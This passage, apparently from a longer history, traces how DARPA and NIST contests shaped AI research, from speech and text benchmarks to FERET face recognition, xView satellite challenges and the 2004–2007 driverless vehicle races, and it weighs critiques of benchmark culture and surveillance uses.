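NIST and DARPA extended the competition format to text retrieval in 1992 with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Nobody could read hundreds of thousands of documents to find every relevant one, so NIST pooled the documents that the competing systems ranked highest, had people judge only those, and counted everything else as irrelevant. This made the test affordable and let researchers reuse the judgments for years, but a later system could lose points for finding a relevant document outside the pool. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which the Navy ran with DARPA's support, programs processed news reports of terrorism in Latin America and filled in forms about who had attacked whom.

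In 2002, IBM researchers introduced BLEU, which became the standard score for machine translation, the subject of Pierce's 1966 report. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a program's output shares with human translations. DARPA adopted it for its translation tests. In a speech that year, which DARPA released, Wayne said that language technology would change "the way terrorists are detected, conflicts avoided, wars fought and won". One of his programs, Babylon, aimed to help American troops abroad talk with local civilians, soldiers and prisoners.

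These contests needed large collections of recordings and text that no single laboratory could afford. DARPA asked for an organization to supply them, and the University of Pennsylvania founded the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992, according to Penn's *Machine Language*. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) says that limited access to shareable data had held research back. The consortium also supplied data to researchers outside the contests, and its catalog still includes the naval recordings of 1987. DARPA's tests opened to foreign teams in 1992, so the agency's testing practices reached laboratories it didn't fund.

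Computer vision adopted the competition format through government face recognition tests and NIST data. In 1993 Bell Labs researchers improved a NIST dataset of handwritten digits and released it as MNIST, which became one of the most famous datasets in machine learning. Academic conferences began to hold contests without DARPA or NIST, and companies such as Netflix paid for their own. ImageNet, which university researchers built in the late 2000s, had about 1.3 million labeled images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet, a neural network that learned by adjusting millions of numerical weights, had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its success persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

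The link from DARPA to the naval test, TREC and the Linguistic Data Consortium is documented. The link to ImageNet is less direct, and its organizers could have learned the format from other academic contests. The results had both military and civilian uses. Olive, who worked at DARPA, listed call centers, travel reservations, dictation and closed captioning among the civilian uses.

### Benchmarks and the single approach

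Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks brought AI fast progress and eventually a single dominant approach, which they call an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one crop. Researchers who accepted DARPA's tasks gave up some control of their research agenda, but could stop arguing about what intelligence is. Using accuracy as the score let them settle disputes quickly, but gave them less reason to value programs that were simple, easy to explain or needed little computation to train. Once leading conferences expected record scores, the safest career choice was to make a small improvement to the current best program.

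For about 25 years the field nonetheless stayed varied, and decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at different times. Koch and Peterson explain that data and computing power were scarce, so the methods were about equally accurate, and reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored programs that learned from little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced those plots.

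After 2012, neural networks gained far more than other methods from bigger datasets and graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. Influence then moved to companies that owned data and computers. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent somewhat more than $6 billion. An unnamed Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easiest approach because it guaranteed gains, even if they might shrink.

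To measure the narrowing of AI research, one study searched 90,000 papers that 14 leading conferences published between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five approaches. The number of deep learning papers multiplied from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

The count is good evidence that the field narrowed, but much weaker evidence of why. The papers counted begin six years after DARPA's first test, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The break came when hardware and data changed, long after benchmarks had become common. Koch and Peterson claim only that benchmarks created the conditions for the narrowing, and their interviews make that plausible. But the field might have converged without benchmarks, given the same chips and data.

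Benchmarks can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. Church and Liberman suggest that researchers were slow to accept deep networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was good, and that shared benchmarks helped. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, however, benchmark results had counted against neural networks because support vector machines scored better. Benchmarks measure which method works best with the data and computers available at the time, and a field that treats the results as a forecast can drop a method too early.

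### Researchers' memories of the change

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Senior academics remembered a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables. By their account, researchers judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before, and knew one another well enough not to need standard tests.

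Many of the interviewees placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, a decade after the naval test. Only one credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. This person recalled that the agency had funded wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough before Tether arrived, and that under him it wanted to see metrics every year. Others named Wayne and Sears. These accounts are compatible if speech researchers changed first and Tether later extended yearly measurement to the rest of the field.

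The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some regretted that funders had become less willing to take risks and had neglected ideas that scored badly at first, including neural networks until about 2011. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and freed the field from methods that were elegant but didn't work. Nearly all the interviewees now found benchmarks insufficient, although many still thought them necessary. One complained that the typical paper aims for another 2 percent improvement and the bold type that marks the best score in a table. The interviewers found some interviewees through the recommendations of others, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

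### What a score leaves out

By 2026 the best systems scored close to the maximum on many leading benchmarks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of sixty language model tests which found that the usual response to such scores is to write a harder benchmark. They also cite evidence from 2025 that a handful of companies raised their public rankings through undisclosed private testing. Such tactics were harder in DARPA's early tests, which were small enough for the organizers to know every entrant.

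Lotfi and colleagues mainly argue that judging work by current scores makes it harder for an idea to survive until someone finds a second use for it. For example, linguists and machine learning researchers working on translation developed the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the relevant parts of its input. It later became central to chatbot models and to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Neural translation existed in 1997 but became competitive only in the 2010s, when computers, data and training methods had improved enough.

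The critics' case is hard to prove because their examples all succeeded in the end. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the discoveries that benchmarks prevented, and they compare the problem to protecting species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison gives a reason to keep some variety in research but no way to decide how much to give up for it.

Lotfi and colleagues think the harm is greatest in research on AI safety, including whether systems follow human values and whether people can understand their decisions. A speech recognizer can be checked against the words the speaker said, but no such fact settles what counts as fair or safe, so people have to agree on a standard before anyone can score a system. They cite a 2017 result by Alexandra Chouldechova showing that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool predicts which prisoners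 will commit another crime. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, only 20 will. In both groups, the tool flags 80 percent of those who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

By those two measures, the tool treats the groups equally. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not have offended, or 20 percent. In the second it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would not have offended, or 5 percent. An innocent person in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be flagged. Nobody can equalize all three measures unless the tool makes no mistakes or the groups offend at the same rate, and combining the measures into one score means deciding whose errors matter more.

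Lotfi and colleagues distinguish too sharply between capability and safety. People can check whether a chatbot gave working instructions for a poison almost as easily as they can check a transcript. But one such check can't measure safety as a whole. A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on refusing dangerous ones but would be useless.

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they propose that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and performance and accept the best from each list. Choosing partly at random among papers of similar quality would keep reviewers from all favoring the same easily checked scores. They also want funders to support long-term work that no current test can measure, which resembles what DARPA was doing before 1985. Their most urgent warning is that governments are starting to write benchmarks into their rules for AI, and a legal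 standard is much harder to revise than a habit among researchers.

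## Face recognition and satellite image contests

Speech researchers had a shared test by 1987, but face recognition researchers had none until 1994. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) traces the field to Woodrow Bledsoe, who in 1964 used a computer to look for a suspect's photograph in a book of mugshots. An undisclosed intelligence agency paid for the work, and his program processed about 40 pictures an hour. By the early 1990s many papers reported recognition rates above 95 percent, usually on collections of fewer than 50 people. Most laboratories used their own photographs and scoring methods, so nobody could tell whose program was better.

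### The FERET program

In September 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology program, known as FERET. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the office wanted automatic face recognition to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff, and it had spent more than $6.5 million by 1998. P. Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory ran the technical side. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) lists the laboratory's Target Recognition Branch as the authors' address and DARPA as their sponsor.

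FERET combined an open call for proposals with an evaluation campaign. Twenty-four groups sent proposals, and reviewers from the Pentagon and law enforcement awarded five contracts. The winners had to enter the government's tests. Other groups could enter without funding, as several universities and a company called Excalibur did. Three of the contract holders, at MIT, Rutgers and the University of Southern California, had already built face collections, so the sponsor was partly funding people who had chosen to work on face recognition before it supported them.

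Harry Wechsler of George Mason University directed the photography independently of the contestants. His team held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, using the same equipment each time. Each person sat for 5 to 11 pictures. Two showed the face from the front with different expressions, and most of the others showed it turned to one side. Photographers sometimes took a second set after asking the sitter to put on glasses or pull back their hair. Some people returned more than two years later, so researchers could study for the first time how faces change over a year or more. The database contained 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The organizers released 503 of its 1,564 sets to researchers and kept the rest for testing.

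### Rank-one identification

*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) calls the photographs of known people the gallery and a new photograph to identify a probe. The program calculates how much the probe differs from each picture in the gallery and sorts the results. Rank-one identification is the share of probes for which the closest match is the right person.

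Suppose the gallery holds four people, and the program compares a new photograph of each with all four. Lower numbers mean closer matches.

| New photograph | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Rank of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Dev | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

The program mistakes Carla for Ana and gets the others right, so its rank-one score is 3/4, or 75 percent. Carla herself comes second on her own list, so the score for the top two places is 100 percent. In general:

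top-k score = probes whose right person is among the k closest / all probes

Phillips and colleagues reported the score for many values of k because it shows how many pictures a user must look through to find the right one. This is useful to a detective with a stack of candidates. But the calculation assumes that every probe shows somebody in the gallery, so it doesn't penalize a program for always naming someone. Only one part of the first test, in August 1994, measured how well programs rejected people who were not in the gallery.

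That first test used a gallery of 316 people. The second, in March 1995, had 817 and included photographs taken on different dates. In the last round, in September 1996 and March 1997, each program compared 3,816 images with 3,323 others, more than 12 million pairs. Each group had three days to run the test at its own site while an organizer supervised. The organizers gave the images random names so that no program could match by file name, and they ignored speed because they wanted better algorithms more than faster code. The organizers' stated design principles all concerned fair measurement.

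On photographs taken the same day, the best fully automatic program scored 78 percent in 1994 against a gallery of about 300 people, 93 percent in 1995, and 87 percent in 1996 against a larger gallery of 1,196. By March 1997 the best score against 1,196 people was 95 percent. Photographs taken on different days were much harder to match. On these, MIT's program improved from 39 percent in 1995 to 51 percent in 1996, and USC's stayed at 57 to 58 percent while the test became more difficult.

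The organizers also split the gallery into separate groups of about 200 people. On photographs from different days, the programs' average score ranged from 24 percent in one group to 69 percent in another. One University of Maryland program came third in one group and ninth in others. A laboratory that won on a single gallery might have won only because the faces in it happened to suit its program.

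Phillips and colleagues credit the FERET tests with a significant part in the progress of face recognition, but they ran the tests themselves, and there was no comparable set of laboratories working without FERET. Its effect on how researchers measured progress is easier to see. The organizers sent the released photographs to more than 100 groups outside the program. Raji and Fried counted 8,126 citations of FERET, the most for any face dataset in their survey.

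### The vendor tests

By 2000 companies were selling face recognition systems, and that year's Face Recognition Vendor Test evaluated them. It reused the FERET method with 13,872 new photographs of about 1,462 people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress used the USA Patriot Act to order further testing. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that NIST, where Phillips now worked, was testing 14 vendors' systems under that mandate. DARPA and the counterdrug office still took part, according to Cover Pages' *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (2003).

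The Department of Homeland Security later became the main sponsor, and a growing share of the photographs came from government files, including visa pictures of Mexican travelers. By 2018 the test used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people (NIST, 2018). Accuracy had risen sharply, and at least 30 developers had programs that beat the best one from late 2013.

That jump came mostly from work outside the tests. In 2014 Facebook researchers trained a neural network called DeepFace on about four million of the company's profile pictures, and it came close to human accuracy. Other developers adopted the same approach, which had come from academic vision research. NIST's tests measured the improvement and gave buyers a reason to trust it.

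The tests have been open to developers everywhere. In 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, offered prizes for recognizing faces in difficult images, and NIST scored the entries. NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* gives the results. Yitu Technology of China won $25,000 for the program that could best find a face from a video frame among 691,282 portraits while raising a false alarm in only one search in a thousand. NTechLab of Russia won the prize for deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Neither company needed the contest to build its product, but both could then advertise a win certified by an American agency. In 2019 the US government put Yitu on its export blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

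NIST has since split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identity, and a sister program for tasks such as estimating age or spotting doctored pictures. Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, described them in a talk as free, regular and open worldwide (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). Developers submit their software as a black box, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. Grother stressed that a result is neither a certificate nor a purchasing decision.

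IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which says it supplies 600 government agencies, announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in most of NIST's face recognition search tests, including one against 12 million mugshot identities. It also reported more than 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry made. The company chose which results to announce, but NIST produced the rankings. Developers also keep entering NIST's parallel test of whether two pictures show the same person. One update included first entries from Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom and new programs from half a dozen returning developers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

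Searches for Grother's own face illustrate how much the technology has improved. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched with later pictures. Around 2023, leading programs ranked him first even when he wore sunglasses or had his head turned 60 degrees. In 2026 they did so with a full profile.

### False matches and police searches

These successes all come from searches in which the right person is in the database. A police force or a shop often searches for someone who isn't, and then any match is false. The chance of at least one depends on the size of the gallery:

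chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Here *f* is the rate at which the program wrongly matches two different people, and *N* is the number of people in the gallery. When *N* times *f* is small, the chance of a false alarm is roughly *N* times *f*. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a program that makes one false match per million comparisons. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alarms. With a gallery of 12 million and the same setting, nearly every search would return a false match. Operators of large systems therefore require closer matches, and some newer programs keep false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows.

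The rate *f* also differs between groups. NIST reported in 2019 that false matches were more common among women, East Asian and African people, and the very old and very young, with large differences between programs. In Grother's example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The program errs once in 100,000 comparisons within the first group and once in 10 million within the second, and never confuses people across groups. After 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the gallery, the first group has about 200 false matches, 25 times as many as the second group's 8, although the operator applies the same rule to everyone.

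Testers noticed such gaps early. Raji and Fried point out that the 2002 vendor test report described differences by sex and age, and that testers had flagged possible racial bias in the data for the 2000 evaluation. But a headline score averages over everyone, which hides poor results for particular groups, and for years companies had little commercial reason to improve those results. NIST now publishes false match rates by country of birth, age and sex. In 2026, IDEMIA advertised a top-tier fairness result alongside its accuracy, so vendors at least see value in doing well on the measure.

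Face recognition systems with low error rates can still perform badly in the street. Raji and Fried report that across eight police trials in London between 2016 and 2018, 96 percent of the systems' suspect identifications were wrong. That figure is a share of the people flagged, not of everyone who walked past. Almost nobody in a crowd is on a watch list, so even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

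In many police investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak the matches, and an officer compares them with the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong and only the officer can catch the mistake. Grother's examples include Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after a search. FERET's top-k score measured performance on the same kind of ranked list. A good top-k score doesn't show how often a department's searches will return only innocent people, though it would be unfair to blame the score for the arrests, since police looked through mugshots long before it existed.

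The pharmacy chain Rite Aid made the same mistake. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission barred it from using facial recognition for five years after finding that its system had generated thousands of false matches.

### Consent after FERET

FERET's subjects knowingly posed at photography sessions. Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019 and found that this was normal at the time. Papers on the early datasets often included a privacy policy and reported that participants had given informed consent. The 2000 vendor test used unpaid volunteers, whom the organizers briefed and kept anonymous. Sharing was slow because some groups sent images on physical drives.

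In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild replaced studio photographs with more than 13,000 pictures from the web, which showed faces in natural light and ordinary poses. Other researchers then took pictures from Google, Flickr, YouTube and Yahoo News without asking the people in them. Some recorded people in a café, on a campus or in a public square. The average dataset had about 2,000 images before 1996 and 2.6 million after 2014, when neural networks needed more data than photographers could supply. At that scale researchers could not ask each person for permission, and documentation of who was in the pictures also got worse. One group searched Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to add children to its collection.

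The Defense Department's FERET program had stricter collection practices than many of the university and company projects that followed. FERET showed researchers how useful a large shared database was, and may have helped create the demand that web scraping later met. But the documented reasons for scraping are that web pictures were cheap and recognition methods needed large amounts of data, and both would have been true without the Pentagon. Civilian practice also influenced government contests. IARPA's Janus face contests, which began in 2015, used pictures of celebrities and internet personalities that contractors had gathered from the web.

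Consent in the 1990s also had limits. People who sat for FERET could hardly have foreseen that NIST would still be distributing their pictures to approved applicants decades later, as NIST's *Color FERET Database* records. People in the visa and mugshot files had even less choice. NIST does not release those images, which protects them from copying but does not replace the permission of the people shown.

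Raji and Fried conclude that face recognition has a military and policing legacy that its researchers ought to acknowledge. The record of sponsors supports this conclusion for the benchmarks, but less strongly for the technology as a whole, since unlocking phones and sorting holiday pictures became common uses only after companies had their own data and motives.

### Object detection from above

In 2018 the Pentagon ran a public contest on satellite images. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the military and spy agencies, built a dataset called xView. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), the agencies wanted new tools for both national security and disaster response.

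Entrants had to do object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object in an image and names it. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes more than a million labeled objects in 60 classes, covering 1,400 square kilometers. Each pixel covers about 30 centimeters of ground, so a car is roughly 15 pixels long. The classes include buildings, trucks, cargo planes, ships and storage tanks. Some have hundreds of thousands of examples, and the rarest has fewer than 1,000. The score averaged precision over all the classes, so a team could not win by finding only houses and cars.

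The organizers released the images and labels for training and held back a test set. Researchers were still using xView as a benchmark in 2025, in work such as *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). The dataset's license barred commercial use, which kept companies from building the data into products but would be unlikely to stop a foreign army from using it.

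The Defense Innovation Unit ran the second contest, xView2, in 2019 with partners including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Teams received pairs of satellite pictures taken before and after hurricanes, floods, wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Their programs had to outline each building in the first picture and grade its damage in the second on a four-step scale from undamaged to destroyed. The training data covered about 850,000 buildings. Finding the buildings counted for 30 percent of the score and grading the damage for 70 percent.

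Agencies in California and Australia tried models from the contest during wildfires, and search teams working under the United Nations used one in the Turkish city of Adıyaman after the earthquake of February 2023. Crews can use a map of flattened blocks to decide where to drive first. But the models can only detect damage visible from above, so they may miss a building whose lower floors have collapsed under an intact roof.

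The unit ran xView3 in 2021 with Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks ships at sea. Illegal fishing boats often switch off the transponders that broadcast their position. Radar satellites can still detect them at night and through cloud, but a ship in a radar image is a few bright pixels that resemble a rock, an oil platform or a wave. Contestants had to find the objects, decide which were vessels and which of those were fishing, and estimate their length. The organizers published the images, and the leading entrants released their code, which conservation groups and coast guards can adapt without paying for a defense system.

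All three tasks have a close military counterpart. A program that finds trucks and cargo planes for a relief planner can also find them for someone choosing bombing targets. Analysts compare images from before and after an air strike to see whether the target was destroyed, just as xView2's entrants compared images of flooded streets. Navies, like fisheries inspectors, want to find ships that don't broadcast their position. In the year of the first xView contest, Google employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied object detection to drone footage.

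Civilian and military uses of this work overlap only in part. A detector trained on 30-centimeter satellite pixels would need retraining for a drone flying low at an angle. A strike also needs recent pictures, precise coordinates, a weapon and someone with authority to fire it, none of which the contests supplied. The contests gave anyone a large labeled dataset and a set of tested methods, which shortens one step for both relief agencies and armies. A wealthy military could have paid for its own labels, so the open release probably made more difference to those who could not, including charities and small armed groups.

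### From vision papers to surveillance patents

In a broader attempt to measure where such research ends up, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced papers published from 1990 to 2020 at a long-running computer vision conference to the patents that drew on them. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that it covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents.

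A study summarized by Nature Asia (2025) found that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents that the study examined closely, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces and limbs, their behavior while shopping, or the homes, streets and offices they occupied. Papers often called people "objects", which made the purpose of the research harder to see. The United States and China produced far more of the papers linked to these patents than any other country.

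Linking papers to patents is a strength of this design, because a patent shows that somebody saw a use and paid to claim it. The large share about people is also evidence against the idea that surveillance is a marginal application of a neutral science.

The conference and the patent system both grew enormously over the same decades, so some of the fivefold rise would have occurred even if surveillance had stayed a constant share of the field. "Data about people" is also a broad category, which includes the data a car needs to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The 90 percent figure comes from a subset of 100, so it could easily be several points off.

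The study offers only indirect evidence of military sponsorship. In a commentary published alongside it, Jathan Sadowski wrote that the map reveals close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. But a patent identifies its owner and the earlier work it builds on, and gives little information about who funded that work. If a camera company's patent cites one paper funded by a defense agency and another funded by Google, the citations don't show the difference. The armed forces also patent few of their most sensitive systems openly. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that published research leaves out classified work and work that companies keep private, so tracing research through publications is most likely to miss military uses.

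A better test of the sponsor's influence would use the funding acknowledgments in papers. Researchers could compare how often defense-funded papers and others of the same year and topic led to surveillance patents. If the rates were similar, the Pentagon would have had less influence on the field's turn toward surveillance than its critics suppose. Even a large difference would not show whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to people already working on faces, as some of FERET's did.

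## The driverless vehicle races of 2004 to 2007

The speech and image contests scored programs on stored recordings and pictures, so a mistake lowered a team's score. A driverless vehicle also has to act on what its sensors detect, and its mistakes can kill people. DARPA held three races for such vehicles between 2004 and 2007, two in the Mojave Desert and one on the streets of a closed air base. Several people who led teams or wrote software for the races later founded or ran driverless car companies.

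### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA first pursued driverless vehicles through contracts. Strategic Computing, the program behind the 1987 speech test, spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes a dispute between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn wanted to develop general technology and let uses follow, while Cooper wanted specific military uses to guide its development. Congress would pay only for concrete objectives and milestones, which favored Cooper. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the DARPA manager Clint Kelly helped outline three applications that would interest the armed services, including a self-driving truck.

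The contractor Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle in nine months, according to Lockheed Martin, the company's successor. The eight-wheeled truck carried its own computers, a color camera and a laser scanner with a range of 20 meters. Its electronics ran so hot that engineers packed them in dry ice, FlightGlobal reported.

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) compares DARPA's targets for the truck with the results. DARPA wanted it to drive on roads at up to 10 kilometers per hour in 1985 and 80 by 1990. It averaged 3 over a one-kilometer run in 1985, reached 10 in 1986 and had a top speed of 20 in 1987. Off the road it managed 3.5 to 5 kilometers per hour, close to the target for 1987, and completed about three quarters of its runs. But the engineers had picked routes without obstacles too small for the truck to detect,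 so these speeds were a poor guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar ground.

A self-driving vehicle from the German armed forces' university in Munich reached 100 kilometers per hour on an autobahn, though it could not detect obstacles. At Carnegie Mellon, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer from recordings of a person driving, and by 1991 it was controlling a vehicle at over 80 kilometers per hour. Research on driverless vehicles was therefore well established before DARPA offered a prize, and defense money already funded much of it in the United States.

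### Congress's goal and DARPA's problem

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The act referred to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which could mean vehicles that a person steers from a distance. DARPA chose a harder problem and asked for vehicles that drove themselves.

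DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains why the agency wanted a race. Only a few groups worked on driverless ground vehicles, and they mainly sought fundamental understanding. They tested prototypes at very low speeds on increasingly difficult terrain, expecting faster computers to make higher speeds possible later. DARPA instead put speed first. It made navigation easy by marking the route with closely spaced satellite positioning (GPS) points, and it set a minimum average speed of about 15 to 20 miles per hour, fast enough to be useful to an army. The prize would go to the fastest vehicle to finish a desert course in under ten hours.

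The races are a well-documented case of a sponsor using a scoring rule to change a field's research agenda. A laboratory that kept studying difficult terrain at walking pace could not win. DARPA picked the Mojave because it resembled the places in the Middle East where American troops were operating, and it described the 2005 route as representative of resupply missions. DARPA (2014) later said its long-term aim was to replace people in hazardous military operations.

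### Who could enter and what they had to share

In 2004 DARPA barred federal agencies from the race and banned teams from using federal money to prepare. The rules for 2005 required each team leader to be a US citizen and prohibited teams from charging their costs to a government contract. Teams could use government-funded software or test ranges only if every other team could too. The agency wanted people who had never worked on a defense problem, and 160 of the 195 teams that applied in 2005 were new to the contest.

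The ban on contract money did not remove the advantages of earlier funding. Tweney (2005) reported in *Eyes on the Prize* that Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, had received DARPA money for more than eight years. Carnegie Mellon had contributed software to the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The two universities took the first three places in 2005. The Gray Team, an outsider from Louisiana backed by an insurance company, came fourth.

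Private sponsors helped fund the teams. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen, Android, Red Bull and a venture capital firm, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf also gave money. Thrun put the cost of the project at about $500,000. He told Tweney that he could not have raised it for the fifth or twenty-fifth race of its kind, because sponsors were paying to be part of something unusual. DARPA's speech tests, by contrast, could run year after year because the agency also funded the laboratories that entered them.

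DARPA required teams to write technical papers on their sensors, software and testing, and it published the papers. The agency also ran an online forum where the 2004 teams traded ideas about detecting obstacles and finding sponsors.

The safety rules were strict and mostly protected bystanders and staff. For 2005, DARPA issued each semifinalist a radio-controlled emergency stop and tested it before letting the vehicle attempt the qualifying course. In the race, vehicles started five minutes apart, and a DARPA crew in a pickup truck followed each one, ready to stop it. At sunset the organizers halted TerraMax, a 30,000-pound truck from the military vehicle maker Oshkosh, to protect the crew behind it, and let it finish the next morning. To protect desert tortoises, DARPA had 20 biologists map their burrows along the 2004 route and put up barriers around them, according to Route Fifty's *Robot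 racers* (2004).

### The two desert races

The figures below come from DARPA's reports and from accounts by the teams.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles that started | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Distance | 142 miles | 132 miles | about 60 miles |
| Finishers | none | 5 | 6, three of them with human help |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon, by about 19 minutes |
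| Prize money | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $3.5 million for the top three |

On March 13, 2004, one vehicle flipped at its first sharp turn and another got tangled in wire. A third went through a fence and couldn't get back to the road. Carnegie Mellon's Hummer, built with an estimated $3 million of parts and labor, went farthest, at 7.4 miles. It broke off its front fender, lost its sensors, left the track, got stuck and caught fire.

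Nineteen months later, Stanford's Volkswagen, named Stanley, finished first. Its lasers measured the ground close to the car, while its camera saw farther but couldn't measure distance as the lasers did. The software used the laser readings to learn what drivable ground looked like, then looked for similar ground farther ahead in the camera image. Sven Strohband, a lead engineer on the team, told Smithsonian magazine (*How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*) that nobody had programmed a definition of a drivable road. DARPA concluded that the race had been largely a contest of software, since every vehicle was mechanically able to finish.

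The course may account for some of the improvement. In 2004 the mountain switchbacks came within the first eight miles, while the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and ended with its steepest pass. But the order of obstacles can't explain how five vehicles covered 132 miles. DARPA's claim that there would have been little progress without the contest deserves the same caution as other organizers' claims. The incentives were at least strong enough to get many people working very hard on a neglected problem in a short time.

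DARPA told Congress that the 2005 race cost about $7.8 million plus the $2 million prize. Route Fifty put the 2004 race at about $13 million, including a $1 million prize that nobody won. Without the unclaimed prize, these figures add up to about $21.8 million. Tweney reported a DARPA estimate of $22 million for the Grand Challenge, which probably covers both desert races.

### City streets

The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Eleven robots shared the roads with one another and with dozens of human-driven cars, and had to obey California's traffic laws. The teams received a digital road map a day ahead and a list of checkpoints on the morning of the race. DARPA gave time penalties for dangerous or incorrect driving and could expel a vehicle, so the results depended partly on how carefully the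 robots drove.

The funding rules had also changed by 2007. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) report in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that DARPA gave research contracts to some teams, including their own at Carnegie Mellon. Kash (2007) wrote in *R&D, DARPA style* that the prize money itself had been in doubt until defense officials found a way to restore it. Because the 2007 race combined a prize with ordinary research funding, it can't show what a prize achieves alone.

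Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won the 2007 Urban Challenge, followed by Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania finished with some human help. Boss used its error recovery routines 17 times. The car twice mistook an empty road for a blocked one and made a U-turn, which added two miles to its drive.

Urmson and colleagues acknowledged that the event had left out features of city driving such as pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, recalled ten years later that dummies were used to test whether the cars would stop for people. The accounts may describe different parts of the event, but either way the final was easier than ordinary city driving. Urmson and colleagues also warned that engineers did not yet know how to show that such a complex system was safe enough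 to deploy.

### The collision between MIT and Cornell

Robots collided twice during the six-hour race and had at least five near misses. The best-documented collision involved MIT's Land Rover, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, reconstructed it from the records of both cars:

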